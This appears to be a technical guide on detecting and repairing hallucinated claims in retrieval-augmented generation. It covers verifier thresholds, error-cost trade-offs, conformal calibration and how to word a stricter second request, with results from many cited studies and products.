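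One news summary contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date, and the verifier gave the claim a score of 0.00. Replacing the claim with a sentence from the source ("She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison") kept the prison term, as did rewriting it ("She could face 15 years in prison"). Deleting the claim removed the prison term only because the splitter had left both details in one claim, so a finer splitter would have reduced the loss.

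Rewriting worked less often than this example suggests. Of the 3,014 claims below the threshold, 913 ended up with an accepted rewrite and 459 with source text. The software deleted the other 1,642, more than half.

Three language models then judged whether each complete answer contained unsupported content. The table shows the share of answers in which they found some and how much of the original text remained.

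| | Unchanged | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Hallucinated, according to Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion removed the most unsupported content and kept the least text, while rewriting did the opposite. The only doubtful part of the ranking is Llama's small difference between source text and rewriting, which was not statistically significant. Part of deletion's advantage is automatic, since a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be unsupported and an empty one has none.

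The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. In one restaurant description, the software replaced a claim about the classy ambience with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement counts as text kept, even though the customer gets a complaint about the menu instead of a remark about the ambience.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39 percentage points with Qwen as judge, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Qwen's figure may be too high, because the same model was also used to select which claims to delete. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (read in the same way as Fleiss' kappa), ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Agreement with the human labels on the unchanged answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The ranking of the repairs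 is therefore much better established than any of the percentages.

Results also varied by task. Deletion lowered Qwen's hallucination rate by about 48 points in both summarisation and question answering, but by only 34 points in data-to-text writing. Data-to-text answers made up 578 of the 916, so they have the most influence on the totals in the table.

### Edits to answers marked clean

The detector flagged 176 answers in which the annotators found nothing unsupported. The software edited 83.5% of these, compared with 98.1% of the answers that contained marked words. In the clean answers it edited, deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims. Across all 176, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%.

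A share this high is to be expected given the verifier's error rate. The flagged answers averaged nearly nine claims each. If the verifier wrongly flags 27.1% of supported claims and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 94% of fully supported nine-claim answers.

The 83.5% applies only to clean answers that failed the first check. The test set had 1,757 clean answers, and the first check passed 1,581 of them. The software edited about 147 (8%) of the clean answers and about 726 (77%) of the 943 answers with marked words. A developer with a verifier this prone to false alarms should put a more precise check in front of it, as this design does, and accept that the first check will miss some bad answers.

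The study does not show whether editing the clean answers did any harm, because no person compared the versions. Before any repair, Qwen flagged unsupported content in 74.4% of these 176 answers, Llama in 78.4% and Gemma in 97.7%. The judges may have been wrong, or the annotators may have missed real errors, as they did in many of the answers that Yu and colleagues reviewed. Some edits probably removed unsupported words and others damaged sound answers. Measuring harm to correct answers requires an experiment in which the right answer is known.

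### Applying the results to a loop

No one rated the repaired answers for usefulness, completeness or fluency, so the study can't show, for instance, whether the shorter answer left after deletion would serve a customer better than the longer one with more unsupported claims.

Although the detector is older, its F1 for whole answers, 79.6, is not far below that of newer work. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports 81.8 for a newer detector with 2 billion parameters, and cites 83.9 for another system, RAG-HAT. The older detector was the best of five training runs. One of the other runs failed outright, and the remaining three scored within about two points of the best.

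Newer models still perform unevenly on RAGTruth. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a judge and got AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.935 across the three tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted without fine-tuning, got 0.820 to 0.888. Its F1 was 86.2 for data-to-text writing, where most answers are hallucinated, but only 60.0 for question answering and 57.3 for summaries. A team with enough labelled answers may do better by training a small checker than by prompting a newer general model.

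These figures all come from one dataset with fairly short sources, and human labels may be less reliable for longer ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, individual annotators labelling a newer benchmark with long documents were about 77% accurate. Accuracy was 89% where two annotators agreed.

When the software repaired claims, it left every claim above the threshold unchanged. Regenerating the answer risks dropping or altering those claims, but it can also supply something the first draft lacked, which deleting claims can't do.

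Niu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to regeneration and scored it with human labels. For each of 450 tasks, they took one answer from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B and used a fine-tuned detector to choose between them. A random choice gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and choosing the answer with fewer flagged stretches gave 41.1%. When they accepted only answers with no flags, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 tasks had no such answer. Those were probably the harder tasks, so part of the fall comes from leaving them out. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the three rates were 9.8%, 5.6% and 4.8%, and only two tasks had no acceptable answer. Regenerating with the same model might reduce hallucinations less, because the second draft is more likely to repeat the first one's errors.

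## Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.50 is the best choice only if the support score is an accurate probability and a miss is exactly as harmful as a false alarm. Few systems meet both conditions, so developers have to choose the threshold using labelled examples and an estimate of how harmful each kind of error is.

### From a labelled sample to a threshold

1. Draw a random sample of recent questions, with the passages the search returned and the model's first drafts. Have people label each claim as supported or unsupported by those passages.
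2. Run the check on every claim and save the raw scores.
3. Set half of the questions aside.
4. On the other half, count the false alarms and misses at a range of thresholds, for instance every 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95.
5. Estimate what a false alarm and a miss cost, and pick the threshold with the lowest total.
6. Count both errors again on the questions set aside, and treat those counts as the estimate of live performance.

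The last step is necessary because the threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by chance. The data should be split by question so that claims from one answer don't end up in both halves.

The sample has to include drafts that passed the check. A team that labels only flagged drafts can measure precision but not recall, because it never sees the unsupported claims that the check missed. The accuracy of the recall estimate depends on the number of unsupported claims in the sample, not on the sample's total size. With 50 unsupported claims and a recall of 86%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 5% of claims are unsupported, the team has to label about 1,000 claims to find 50 unsupported ones. To save work, it can label every claim with a low score but only one in ten of the rest, and count each of those ten times. This makes the estimate of misses noisier,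 because it rests on fewer labelled claims.

If the loop regenerates whole answers, the team should count false alarms and misses by answer instead of by claim.

### Pricing the two errors

Let r be the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms. If a miss does as much damage as eight false alarms, r is 8. The total cost of a threshold is

cost = false alarms + r × misses

Raising the threshold adds false alarms and removes misses, so it is worthwhile when r is greater than the number of extra false alarms per miss avoided. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' counts for RAGTruth, raising it from 0.10 to 0.50 adds 451 false alarms and avoids 83 misses, or 5.4 false alarms per miss avoided. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 668 false alarms and avoids 63 misses, or 10.6 per miss avoided. Of these three thresholds, 0.10 is best when r is below about 5.4, 0.50 when r is between 5.4 and 10.6, and 0.90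 when r is above about 10.6.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if r = 2 | Cost if r = 8 | Cost if r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1,206 | 2,412 | 9,648 | 24,120 |
| 0.10 | 1,098 | 254 | 1,606 | 3,130 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 1,549 | 171 | 1,891 | 2,917 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 2,217 | 108 | 2,433 | 3,081 | 4,377 |
| Flag everything | 5,715 | 0 | 5,715 | 5,715 | 5,715 |

If r is below about 1.2, having no check gives a lower loss than any of the three thresholds. If r is above about 32, flagging every claim gives a lower loss than a threshold of 0.90, and a system with r that high probably needs a better checker or human review.

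A rough estimate of r is usually enough. At r = 8, the worst of the three thresholds has a loss only 7% higher than the best. Comparing more thresholds doesn't change much. When the four others that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested are included, 0.10 has the lowest loss up to an r of about 4.7, then 0.30 or 0.40 up to about 7.7, and then 0.50 up to about 10.5.

The online shop could estimate r from its own records. Suppose a false alarm costs 5 cents, counting the second model call, the customer's wait and the chance that the new draft is worse. Suppose also that one in 20 customers who see an unsupported promise of free postage claims an $8 refund. A miss then costs 40 cents on average, and r is 8. Unsupported claims that are true cost the shop nothing, so including them in the average lowers r.

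The rule above treats a correct flag as free and assumes that regeneration always works. Let g be the cost of regenerating a correctly flagged claim, in false alarms, and let f be the share of those claims that the second draft repairs. The total becomes

cost = false alarms + g × caught + r × (misses + (1 − f) × caught)

The number caught is the number of unsupported claims minus the misses. Substituting that, and dropping the terms that are the same at every threshold, leaves

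false alarms + (f × r − g) × misses

This is the original rule with a smaller r, so a loop that seldom repairs the errors it catches should flag fewer answers. Varshney and colleagues' repair step fixed 57.6% of the sentences it was right to flag. With that success rate, an r of 8 and a g of 1, the adjusted r is 3.6, and the best of the three thresholds drops from 0.50 to 0.10.

If the score is calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold without a sweep. For a claim with probability p of being supported, passing it has an expected cost of r × (1 − p), and flagging it has an expected cost of p. Flagging is cheaper when

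p < r / (1 + r)

The formula gives 0.50 for an r of 1 and 0.89 for an r of 8, but it fails on uncalibrated scores like those of the RAGTruth verifier. Only 46% of the claims that verifier scored below 0.10 were unsupported, whereas more than 90% would have been if its scores were calibrated.

In Cherif's benchmark, sample agreement and entailment had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy but were much worse calibrated. The average gap between predicted and observed hallucination rates was 0.372 for sample agreement and 0.368 for entailment, compared with 0.083 for semantic entropy with its direction corrected.

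### When unsupported claims are rare

The table applies the RAGTruth verifier's recall (85.8%) and false-alarm rate (27.1%), both at a threshold of 0.50, to 1,000 claims from systems with different base rates.

| Base rate | Unsupported claims | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% (RAGTruth sample) | 174 | 149 | 224 | 40% |
| 5% | 50 | 43 | 257 | 14% |
| 2% | 20 | 17 | 266 | 6% |

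A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unsupported by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.858/0.271, or about 3.2. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 6. For half of the flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 19. With the same recall, the checker could wrongly flag no more than 4.5% of supported claims, or 1.8% if the base rate is 2%.

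The base rate also affects which threshold is best. The number of extra false alarms per miss avoided is proportional to (1 − base rate)/base rate. At a base rate of 5%, having no check is best when r is below about 4.6. Above that, a threshold of 0.10 is the best of the three until r reaches about 22, and 0.90 is best only when r is above about 43. A team that moves to a better model and keeps its old threshold will probably flag too many answers. This calculation may also be optimistic, because a better model's remaining errors could be subtler and harder to catch.

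### Current base rates

Published rates for recent systems range from well under 1% to more than half, depending on the model, the search and what counts as unsupported.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. GPT-5 with keyword search did best. On average, 1.5% of the claims in its GDPR answers and 1.2% of those in its civil-law answers were unsupported or contradicted. At least one such claim appeared in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil-law answers. The GDPR answers averaged 18 claims each, so a low rate per claim still affected a fifth of them. Llama-3.1-8B with keyword search had a claim-level rate of 17.9% on civil law. When GPT-5 used search based on the meaning of the text instead of keywords, its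 claim-level rates rose to 5.6% on the GDPR and 4.9% on civil law. Changing the search method can therefore alter the base rate enough to require a new threshold, even if the model stays the same.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but newer models don't have a single base rate of failures either. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models supported clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and another model judged whether the quotes were sufficient. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 37.8% of its claims and at least partly supported 99.7%. Its base rate is therefore 62% if partial support counts as a failure and 0.3% if it doesn't. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two rates are 26.5% and 0.2%. The labelling instructions should specify how to treat partly supported claims, since this decision can affect the base rate more than the choice of model.

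Poor search results raise the rate further. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), models answered scientific questions from noisy passages. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 for how faithful its claims were to their cited sources, compared with 0.758 for a pipeline that corrected its search results and citations. GPT-5.5's answers were highly relevant to the questions, but it wrote them largely from memory.

A team can't measure its base rate just by counting flags. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers over the same cited answers from four open models of the Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 families. The share of citations that a checker flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Agreement among three of the checkers was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 means that two checkers flag exactly the same citations.

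Much of that spread comes from where each checker's threshold is set. On 208 human-labeled pairs of claims and passages, an entailment model caught 97% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 75% of the supported ones. AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model, caught 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.88. With the thresholds adjusted so that both caught the same share of unsupported claims, they raised similar numbers of false alarms. A team unhappy with a checker's results should try adjusting the threshold before replacing the checker.

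*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search tool Reddit Answers, found a similar disagreement on 2,000 claims. The checker MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported, a prompted judge flagged 11.0%, and only 8.7% were flagged by both. These figures don't establish the true rate of unsupported claims, so the procedure above starts with human labels.

### Guaranteeing a miss rate

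Some teams can't quantify the harm of a miss but can say how many misses they will tolerate. Split conformal calibration turns that limit into a threshold. It uses only the scores of claims that people have labelled unsupported, and it works with any checker.

Suppose the shop has 99 unsupported claims and wants to miss no more than 10% of future ones. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold, flagging any claim that scores at or below it. In general, for n unsupported claims and a miss limit of α, the position in the sorted list is

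k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If a new unsupported claim comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is at or below the threshold in 90 of those places, so the check flags the claim with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however the scores are distributed and whether or not they are calibrated.

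Very low limits need more data. With 99 unsupported claims, a limit of 1% makes the highest score the threshold. With fewer than 99, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to flag everything. Collecting 99 unsupported claims means labelling about 2,000 claims if 5% are unsupported, or about 5,000 if 2% are.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the shop might have drawn. With 99 claims and a limit of 10%, the true miss rate of a threshold set from one sample typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points. A team that needs more certainty can label more claims or set the limit below the miss rate it can accept.

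The method doesn't limit false alarms. On the RAGTruth counts, allowing the verifier to miss at most 10% of unsupported claims would put the threshold between 0.70 and 0.90, where the verifier wrongly flags between 31% and 39% of supported claims. The team should calculate the false-alarm rate before adopting a miss limit, because a weak verifier can meet almost any such limit by flagging most claims.

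The guarantee depends on future unsupported claims resembling the labelled ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Goo and colleagues found that their guarantee held on held-out human-labelled examples, but that whether it holds in a live system depends on how difficult the unsupported examples in the calibration set are. If the shop calibrates on crude errors, such as a claim that it sells aircraft, the threshold will be too low to catch a plausible remark about postage. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating with unsupported examples from the field where the system will be used.

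Two other studies show what can happen when the assumption fails. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used a related method to filter claims from answers. When the filter was calibrated on claims that GPT-4 had written for earlier research, factuality on new test sets sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. *ConformalGuard* (2026) filters unwanted email and limits false alarms instead of misses. With a limit of 1%, a classifier built on the language model BERT and calibrated on one collection of legitimate email wrongly flagged 2.1% of another. A filter using Claude, calibrated and tested on the same two collections, wrongly flagged 0.6%, which was within the limit.

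In a regeneration loop, the stricter request changes how the model writes, so a threshold calibrated on first drafts may not keep its miss rate on second drafts. The calibration data should include both. Each retry also gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. If every draft contains one unsupported claim with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within three drafts is 27%.

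### A security planner's consistency threshold

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use this kind of calibration in a working loop. Their system plans the response to a cyberattack, one action at a time. At each step, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-14B proposes three actions and predicts how much time the recovery would still take after each one, measured in further actions. The system scores how closely the three predictions agree:

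consistency = exp(−0.9 × average squared distance from the mean prediction)

If the consistency is above the threshold, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it withholds that action and gets feedback on it, for example by trying it on a virtual copy of the network or asking an expert. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and generates three new actions.

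To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 cases in which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action, which they define as one that does not bring the recovery closer. With their chosen limit of 5%, the formula gives 101 × 0.95, which rounds up to 96, so the threshold is the 96th lowest consistency score, about 0.9.

Because the predictions are whole numbers, the 0.9 threshold requires all three to be identical. If they are 5, 5 and 6 further actions, the consistency is 0.82 and the system holds back. Any threshold from 0.82 to just below 1 would have the same effect.

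In tests on 25 incidents, the system asked for feedback an average of 2.24 times. About half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary, although each one brought in new information. Removing the option to abstain raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%.

The 5% limit applies to the share of hallucinated proposals that pass, not to the share of chosen actions that are hallucinated. If 6% of proposals were hallucinated and only 5% of those passed, about 0.3% of the chosen actions would be hallucinated, well below the measured 2%. Some of the difference may come from the extra chances to pass in each new round, and some may come from differences between the test incidents and the calibration cases. Like other forms of sample agreement, the consistency score also misses errors that all three predictions share.

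The method is the most useful part for a system that answers from documents. The calibration procedure would work equally well with a support score, and the feedback step illustrates that holding an answer back is more useful when the next attempt gets new evidence.

### Fixed, per-task and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to maintain and needs only one labelled sample. Separate thresholds are worth the extra labelling when tasks differ in their base rate, the harm a miss does or how the checker scores them. In the Reddit audit, finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims under both checkers, 37.5% and 13.5%, although the checkers' overall rates differed. Under the cost rule, a higher base rate justifies a higher threshold, and wrong financial advice probably also does more harm than a wrong film recommendation. However, a higher threshold isn't always right for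 serious subjects. In RH-RAG, a threshold of 0.9 rejected valid legal claims.

Each separate threshold needs enough unsupported claims to measure recall usefully. A shop with 99 of them spread over ten topics has about ten per topic, which is too few. It would do better to keep one threshold for most topics and set another only where it has plenty of data and there is a clear difference, such as between answers about policies and summaries of reviews.

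An adaptive threshold changes with each question. *Cw-CONLI Algorithm*, the description of a project that checks answers with an entailment model, makes the threshold depend on how well the retrieved passages match the question. Weak matches get a strict threshold and strong matches a lenient one. One version switches between the two at a set point, another follows an S-shaped curve, and a third uses a square root:

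threshold = strict − (strict − lenient) × √(retrieval score)

With a strict threshold of 0.9, a lenient one of 0.6 and a retrieval score of 0.64, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.66.

The idea is reasonable, since poor passages lead models to answer from memory. But a high retrieval score shows that a passage is on the right topic, not that it supports every claim in the answer. The shop's returns page matches a question about returns almost perfectly, so this method would relax the check just when the model adds free postage. Each of the three versions also has two to four numbers to tune, and the description gives no evidence that any beats a fixed threshold. A developer should try one only after measuring a fixed threshold, and keep it only if it lowers the total cost on held-out questions.

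### What products and toolkits let users set

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, includes a grounding check. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, users can set a threshold from 0 to 0.99, and the service treats any response that scores below it as a hallucination. The service doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block every response. A separate threshold applies to relevance, or whether the response addresses the question.

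AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the threshold as a required field, so the programming interface has no default. The user guide calls 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for conversational and reasoning tasks on the service's Standard tier, but gives no error rates or test data to support the number.

The same threshold also works differently on the two tiers, because the Classic tier lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while the Standard tier accepts them. AWS tells users to test their thresholds on their own data before changing tiers. An update that leaves out the tier setting resets the check to Classic, so users can also change tiers by accident. The threshold would still be 0.7, but the check would probably flag more well-supported answers that are phrased in a friendly way.

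CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), generates training data from documents and uses a language model to judge whether each answer is grounded. By default, it rejects answers that score below 0.7. If a rejected answer scores below a second cutoff, 0.5 by default, the library first retries it with a prompt that ties the model strictly to the source. It first retries other rejected answers at different temperatures. The documentation doesn't justify either default. Their companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), used 0.8 instead of 0.7 and did not compare thresholds.

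With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.7 would be right if a miss were 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 would be right if it were four times as bad. Neither ratio is absurd, but no one chose the thresholds by weighing misses against false alarms, and the scores are unlikely to be calibrated.

A default threshold copied from a toolkit could behave very differently in a system that uses another scoring method. In the companion study, the researchers scored 3,507 dialogue responses using two methods, with the same judge, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, and the same threshold of 0.5. With G-Eval, which asks for an overall rating, the judge passed 93.7% of the faithful responses, but only 33.1% of the responses it passed were faithful. With CheckEval, which works through a checklist, it passed 65.1% of the faithful responses, and 69.5% of the responses it passed were faithful.

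A developer can still use a default threshold to start collecting data. Bedrock's check has a setting that reports its findings without blocking the response. In a few weeks of running it that way, the team can collect real questions, drafts and scores, then label them and test a range of thresholds before the threshold affects any customer.

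## Writing the stricter second request

When an answer scores below the threshold, the software has to change something before sending a second request, or the model will probably make the same mistake. The developer decides how much of the answer to redo, whether to name the failed claims, whether to search again, whether to ban outside knowledge, and what the model may do when the passages don't contain the answer.

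### Two prompts for one question

The online shop's first request could look like this:

> Answer the customer's question using the passages below. If you can't answer it from them, say so.
>
> Question: Can I return a blender I have opened, and how?
>
> Passage A: You can return opened appliances within 30 days with a receipt.
>
> Passage B: To start a return, go to your account page.

The draft promised free return postage, which neither passage mentions. The second request repeats everything above and adds these lines:

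| Added line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Your last answer was: "You can return an opened blender within 30 days with a receipt. Start from your account page. Return postage is free." | Gives the model the three good claims to keep |
| The passages do not appear to support this claim: "Return postage is free." | Shows the model where the problem is |
| Correct or remove that claim and leave the rest unchanged. | Lowers the risk of new errors in claims that passed |
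| If a passage does support the claim, restate it in the passage's own words. | Protects a good claim that the check flagged by mistake |
| Use only the passages, even if you know something else to be true. | Discourages the model from replacing one remembered claim with another |
| If the passages leave part of the question open, write "Our help pages don't say" for that part and answer the rest. | Offers an alternative to guessing, in a fixed phrase that the software can recognise |
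| Return only the revised answer. | Keeps apologies and remarks about the correction out of the customer's view |

If a new search finds the shop's page on postage, the software adds it as Passage C.

### Redoing the answer or only the failed claims

Every claim the model rewrites could be wrong. Suppose each claim in a new draft has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported. Regenerating a 20-claim answer then has a 33% chance of producing at least one unsupported claim, compared with 2% for rewriting a single claim. Regenerating all four claims about the blender carries only an 8% risk and avoids having to fit a new sentence into old text. Deleting the failed claim adds no new text that could be wrong, but *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that it loses more of the answer.

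Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that screens the output of AI applications, can correct individual sentences in an answer. katelynrothney (2024) announced the feature in a company blog post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, as a response to customers who wanted to do more than block flagged answers. When the service finds an ungrounded sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source documents. If the documents contain nothing related, the service may remove the sentence. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to agree with them. This happens before the user sees the answer.

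Microsoft's documentation for the feature, *Groundedness detection*, labels correction a preview and states that the check supports only English. In one of its examples, the service changes a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane to match the source. That change is right only if the software supplied the right patient's record. In another, a customer asks for the current interest rate. The draft answer gives 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer gives 4.5% but leaves out the date, which the customer would need to judge whether the rate is still current. Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives an error rate for the corrections.

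*RH-RAG*, the system for writing long documents from private sources, combines limited rewriting with new searches. It is meant for organisations that can't send confidential files to an outside provider, so it runs on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A planner outlines the document, and a writer model drafts each section from retrieved passages. If a section's coverage is below 0.8, the system runs a new search based on the failed claims, for up to three rounds. In each round, a separate rewriter model receives the section, its failed claims and the new evidence.

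The prompt tells the rewriter to change only statements connected with the failed claims and to keep the rest of the wording and structure. If the new evidence is still insufficient, the rewriter has to remove or weaken the claim. It returns the whole section, so the software doesn't have to splice sentences together. A developer who copies this design can compare the two versions and check any sentence that changed without being flagged.

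The system was tested on 60 books, financial reports and sets of court documents. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B with and without the checker. SUMMAC and AlignScore automatically measure how well a text agrees with its source, and higher scores mean closer agreement.

| Documents | SUMMAC without checker | SUMMAC with checker | AlignScore without checker | AlignScore with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
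| Literary | 41.7 | 47.6 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Financial | 42.8 | 48.7 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Legal | 41.4 | 47.5 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

The gains are consistent, but removing the checker also removed the new searches and the rewriter, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three. SUMMAC, like the checker, relies on an entailment model, so some of the gain in SUMMAC scores may come from rewriting text to suit that kind of model. GPT-4o, with retrieved passages but no checker, scored 48.7 and 78.8 on the financial documents, almost the same as Mistral-7B with the full loop. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what the loop would add to a stronger model.

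Raising the threshold to 0.9 improved both measures slightly but required more rounds of revision. In the legal documents, the checker rejected valid claims because their specialist phrasing did not appear in the retrieved passages. The extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate. The two measures may not show this damage, because a text can lose a valid claim and still agree with its source.

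Whether a repair deletes or rewrites weak claims may matter less than which sources the search found. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had Qwen3-4B write research briefs with citations and tried three repairs: dropping weak claims, rewriting them, and attaching different citations. All three raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported, by similar amounts. But they also lost citations to relevant papers, and none beat the unrepaired drafts on a measure that combined support for claims with citation of relevant papers.

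### Naming the failed claims

The second request can include only the fact that the answer failed, or it can also include an explanation of what was wrong. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these options on 450 answers that Llama-2-7B had written for RAGTruth. The same model revised its answers using feedback from RAGLens, a detector that reads a model's internal states. One version of the feedback gave only the detector's verdict, and the other added a word-level explanation.

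| Judge | Original answers hallucinated | After verdict only | After verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Human annotators (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge ranked the detailed feedback first. According to Llama-3.3-70B, the verdict alone reduced the number of hallucinated answers by 7 out of 450, and the explanation reduced it by 21. The explanation also did better in the human evaluation, but by only three answers. Most of the faulty answers stayed faulty with either kind of feedback, perhaps because Llama-2-7B is an old, small model that revises poorly. Naming the claims is still worthwhile in a loop that checks them one at a time, because the software already has the list.

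### Searching again before asking again

A stricter prompt can't supply a fact that the passages lack. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions, supplying short facts from Wikidata and telling the models to use only those facts. The average F1 score, based here on the words an answer shares with the correct one, was 0.579 when the supplied facts were the right ones and 0.005 when they came from an unrelated question. If the search has failed, repeating a strict request with the same passages can at best produce a clear refusal.

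D2R-RAG, which Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, describe, tries to find out what went wrong before choosing a repair. An entailment model tests whether the passages address the question and whether they support the answer. The software also extracts relations from the answer and compares them with a database of known facts, to catch an answer that names the right people but gets the relation between them wrong. It then applies these rules in order:

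1. If the answer conflicts with the database, it has a wrong relation.
2. If the passages don't address the question, the evidence is insufficient.
3. If the passages don't support the answer, the model has been unfaithful to them.

For fact-checking tasks, a further rule compares the model's verdict on a claim with the evidence. The system then picks one repair and reruns the whole process once. It can reword or simplify the question, use a slower model to rank the passages more accurately, retrieve more passages, switch search methods or refresh the search index. None of these repairs tightens the instructions for answering. The system learns which repair to pick from a reward for fixing the answer with little extra time and memory. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, it chose a deeper search roughly 60 to 80% of the time when the diagnosis was insufficient evidence.

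The table compares D2R-RAG with simpler methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. HotpotQA is the set of questions that need facts from more than one document.

| Method | FEVER accuracy | HotpotQA exact matches | HotpotQA time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 56.3% | 36.2% | 1.52 s |
| Rewording the question | 56.7% | 39.8% | 1.60 s |
| Retrieving 20 passages | 61.8% | 40.6% | 1.52 s |
| D2R-RAG, main version | 60.8% | 39.8% | 3.41 s |
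| D2R-RAG, simpler selection | 61.5% | 40.4% | 2.37 s |

Retrieving 20 passages gave the best accuracy on both sets and took less than half as long on HotpotQA as the main version. The simpler selection rule, which Hashemifar and colleagues call context-free, ignores the diagnosis when it picks a repair, yet it did slightly better than the rule that uses the diagnosis. These results don't show that the diagnosis improves the answers, though it is sensible in principle. One weakness may be the test of whether the passages address the question. Entailment models judge statements, so the test suits FEVER's claims better than HotpotQA's questions.

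Retrieving more passages the first time is therefore worth trying before building a diagnosis step. The extra material may do little harm. In Canedo's experiment, a list of 50 facts always included the needed ones, and F1 hardly changed as unrelated facts replaced more of the others. But those facts were one line each, and long passages may be more distracting.

The software should also check how much of each passage the request includes. When Chaganti raised the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%, and most of the gain came by 800 characters. If the first request cut the passages short, the second can include them in full without a new search.

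A simple version of the diagnosis can still prevent wasted retries. Before the second request, the shop can use a judge to check whether the passages answer the customer's question. If they don't, the software searches again; otherwise it keeps them and asks for a rewrite. The blender customer didn't ask about postage, so the software can remove the claim about it. If the question had been about postage, the failed claim would have made a good search query. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) applies a similar principle to systems that search in several steps, keeping the steps that were still valid and repairing from the point of failure.

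### Forbidding outside knowledge

Models can follow a ban on outside knowledge very closely. When Canedo supplied no facts, F1 averaged 0.299 with a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge and 0.035 with one that allowed only the provided facts. That drop is a large loss for a general quiz but mostly a benefit for the shop, because a returns policy recalled from memory could belong to another shop. Some systems don't comply with the ban, such as the commercial product running Gemini 3 Flash in the test described earlier.

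Canedo could not measure how much the ban worsens answers when the right facts are present. Only the strict prompt required a fixed answer format, and changing how the scoring software handled that format reversed the result. A developer comparing two prompts should use the same answer format in both.

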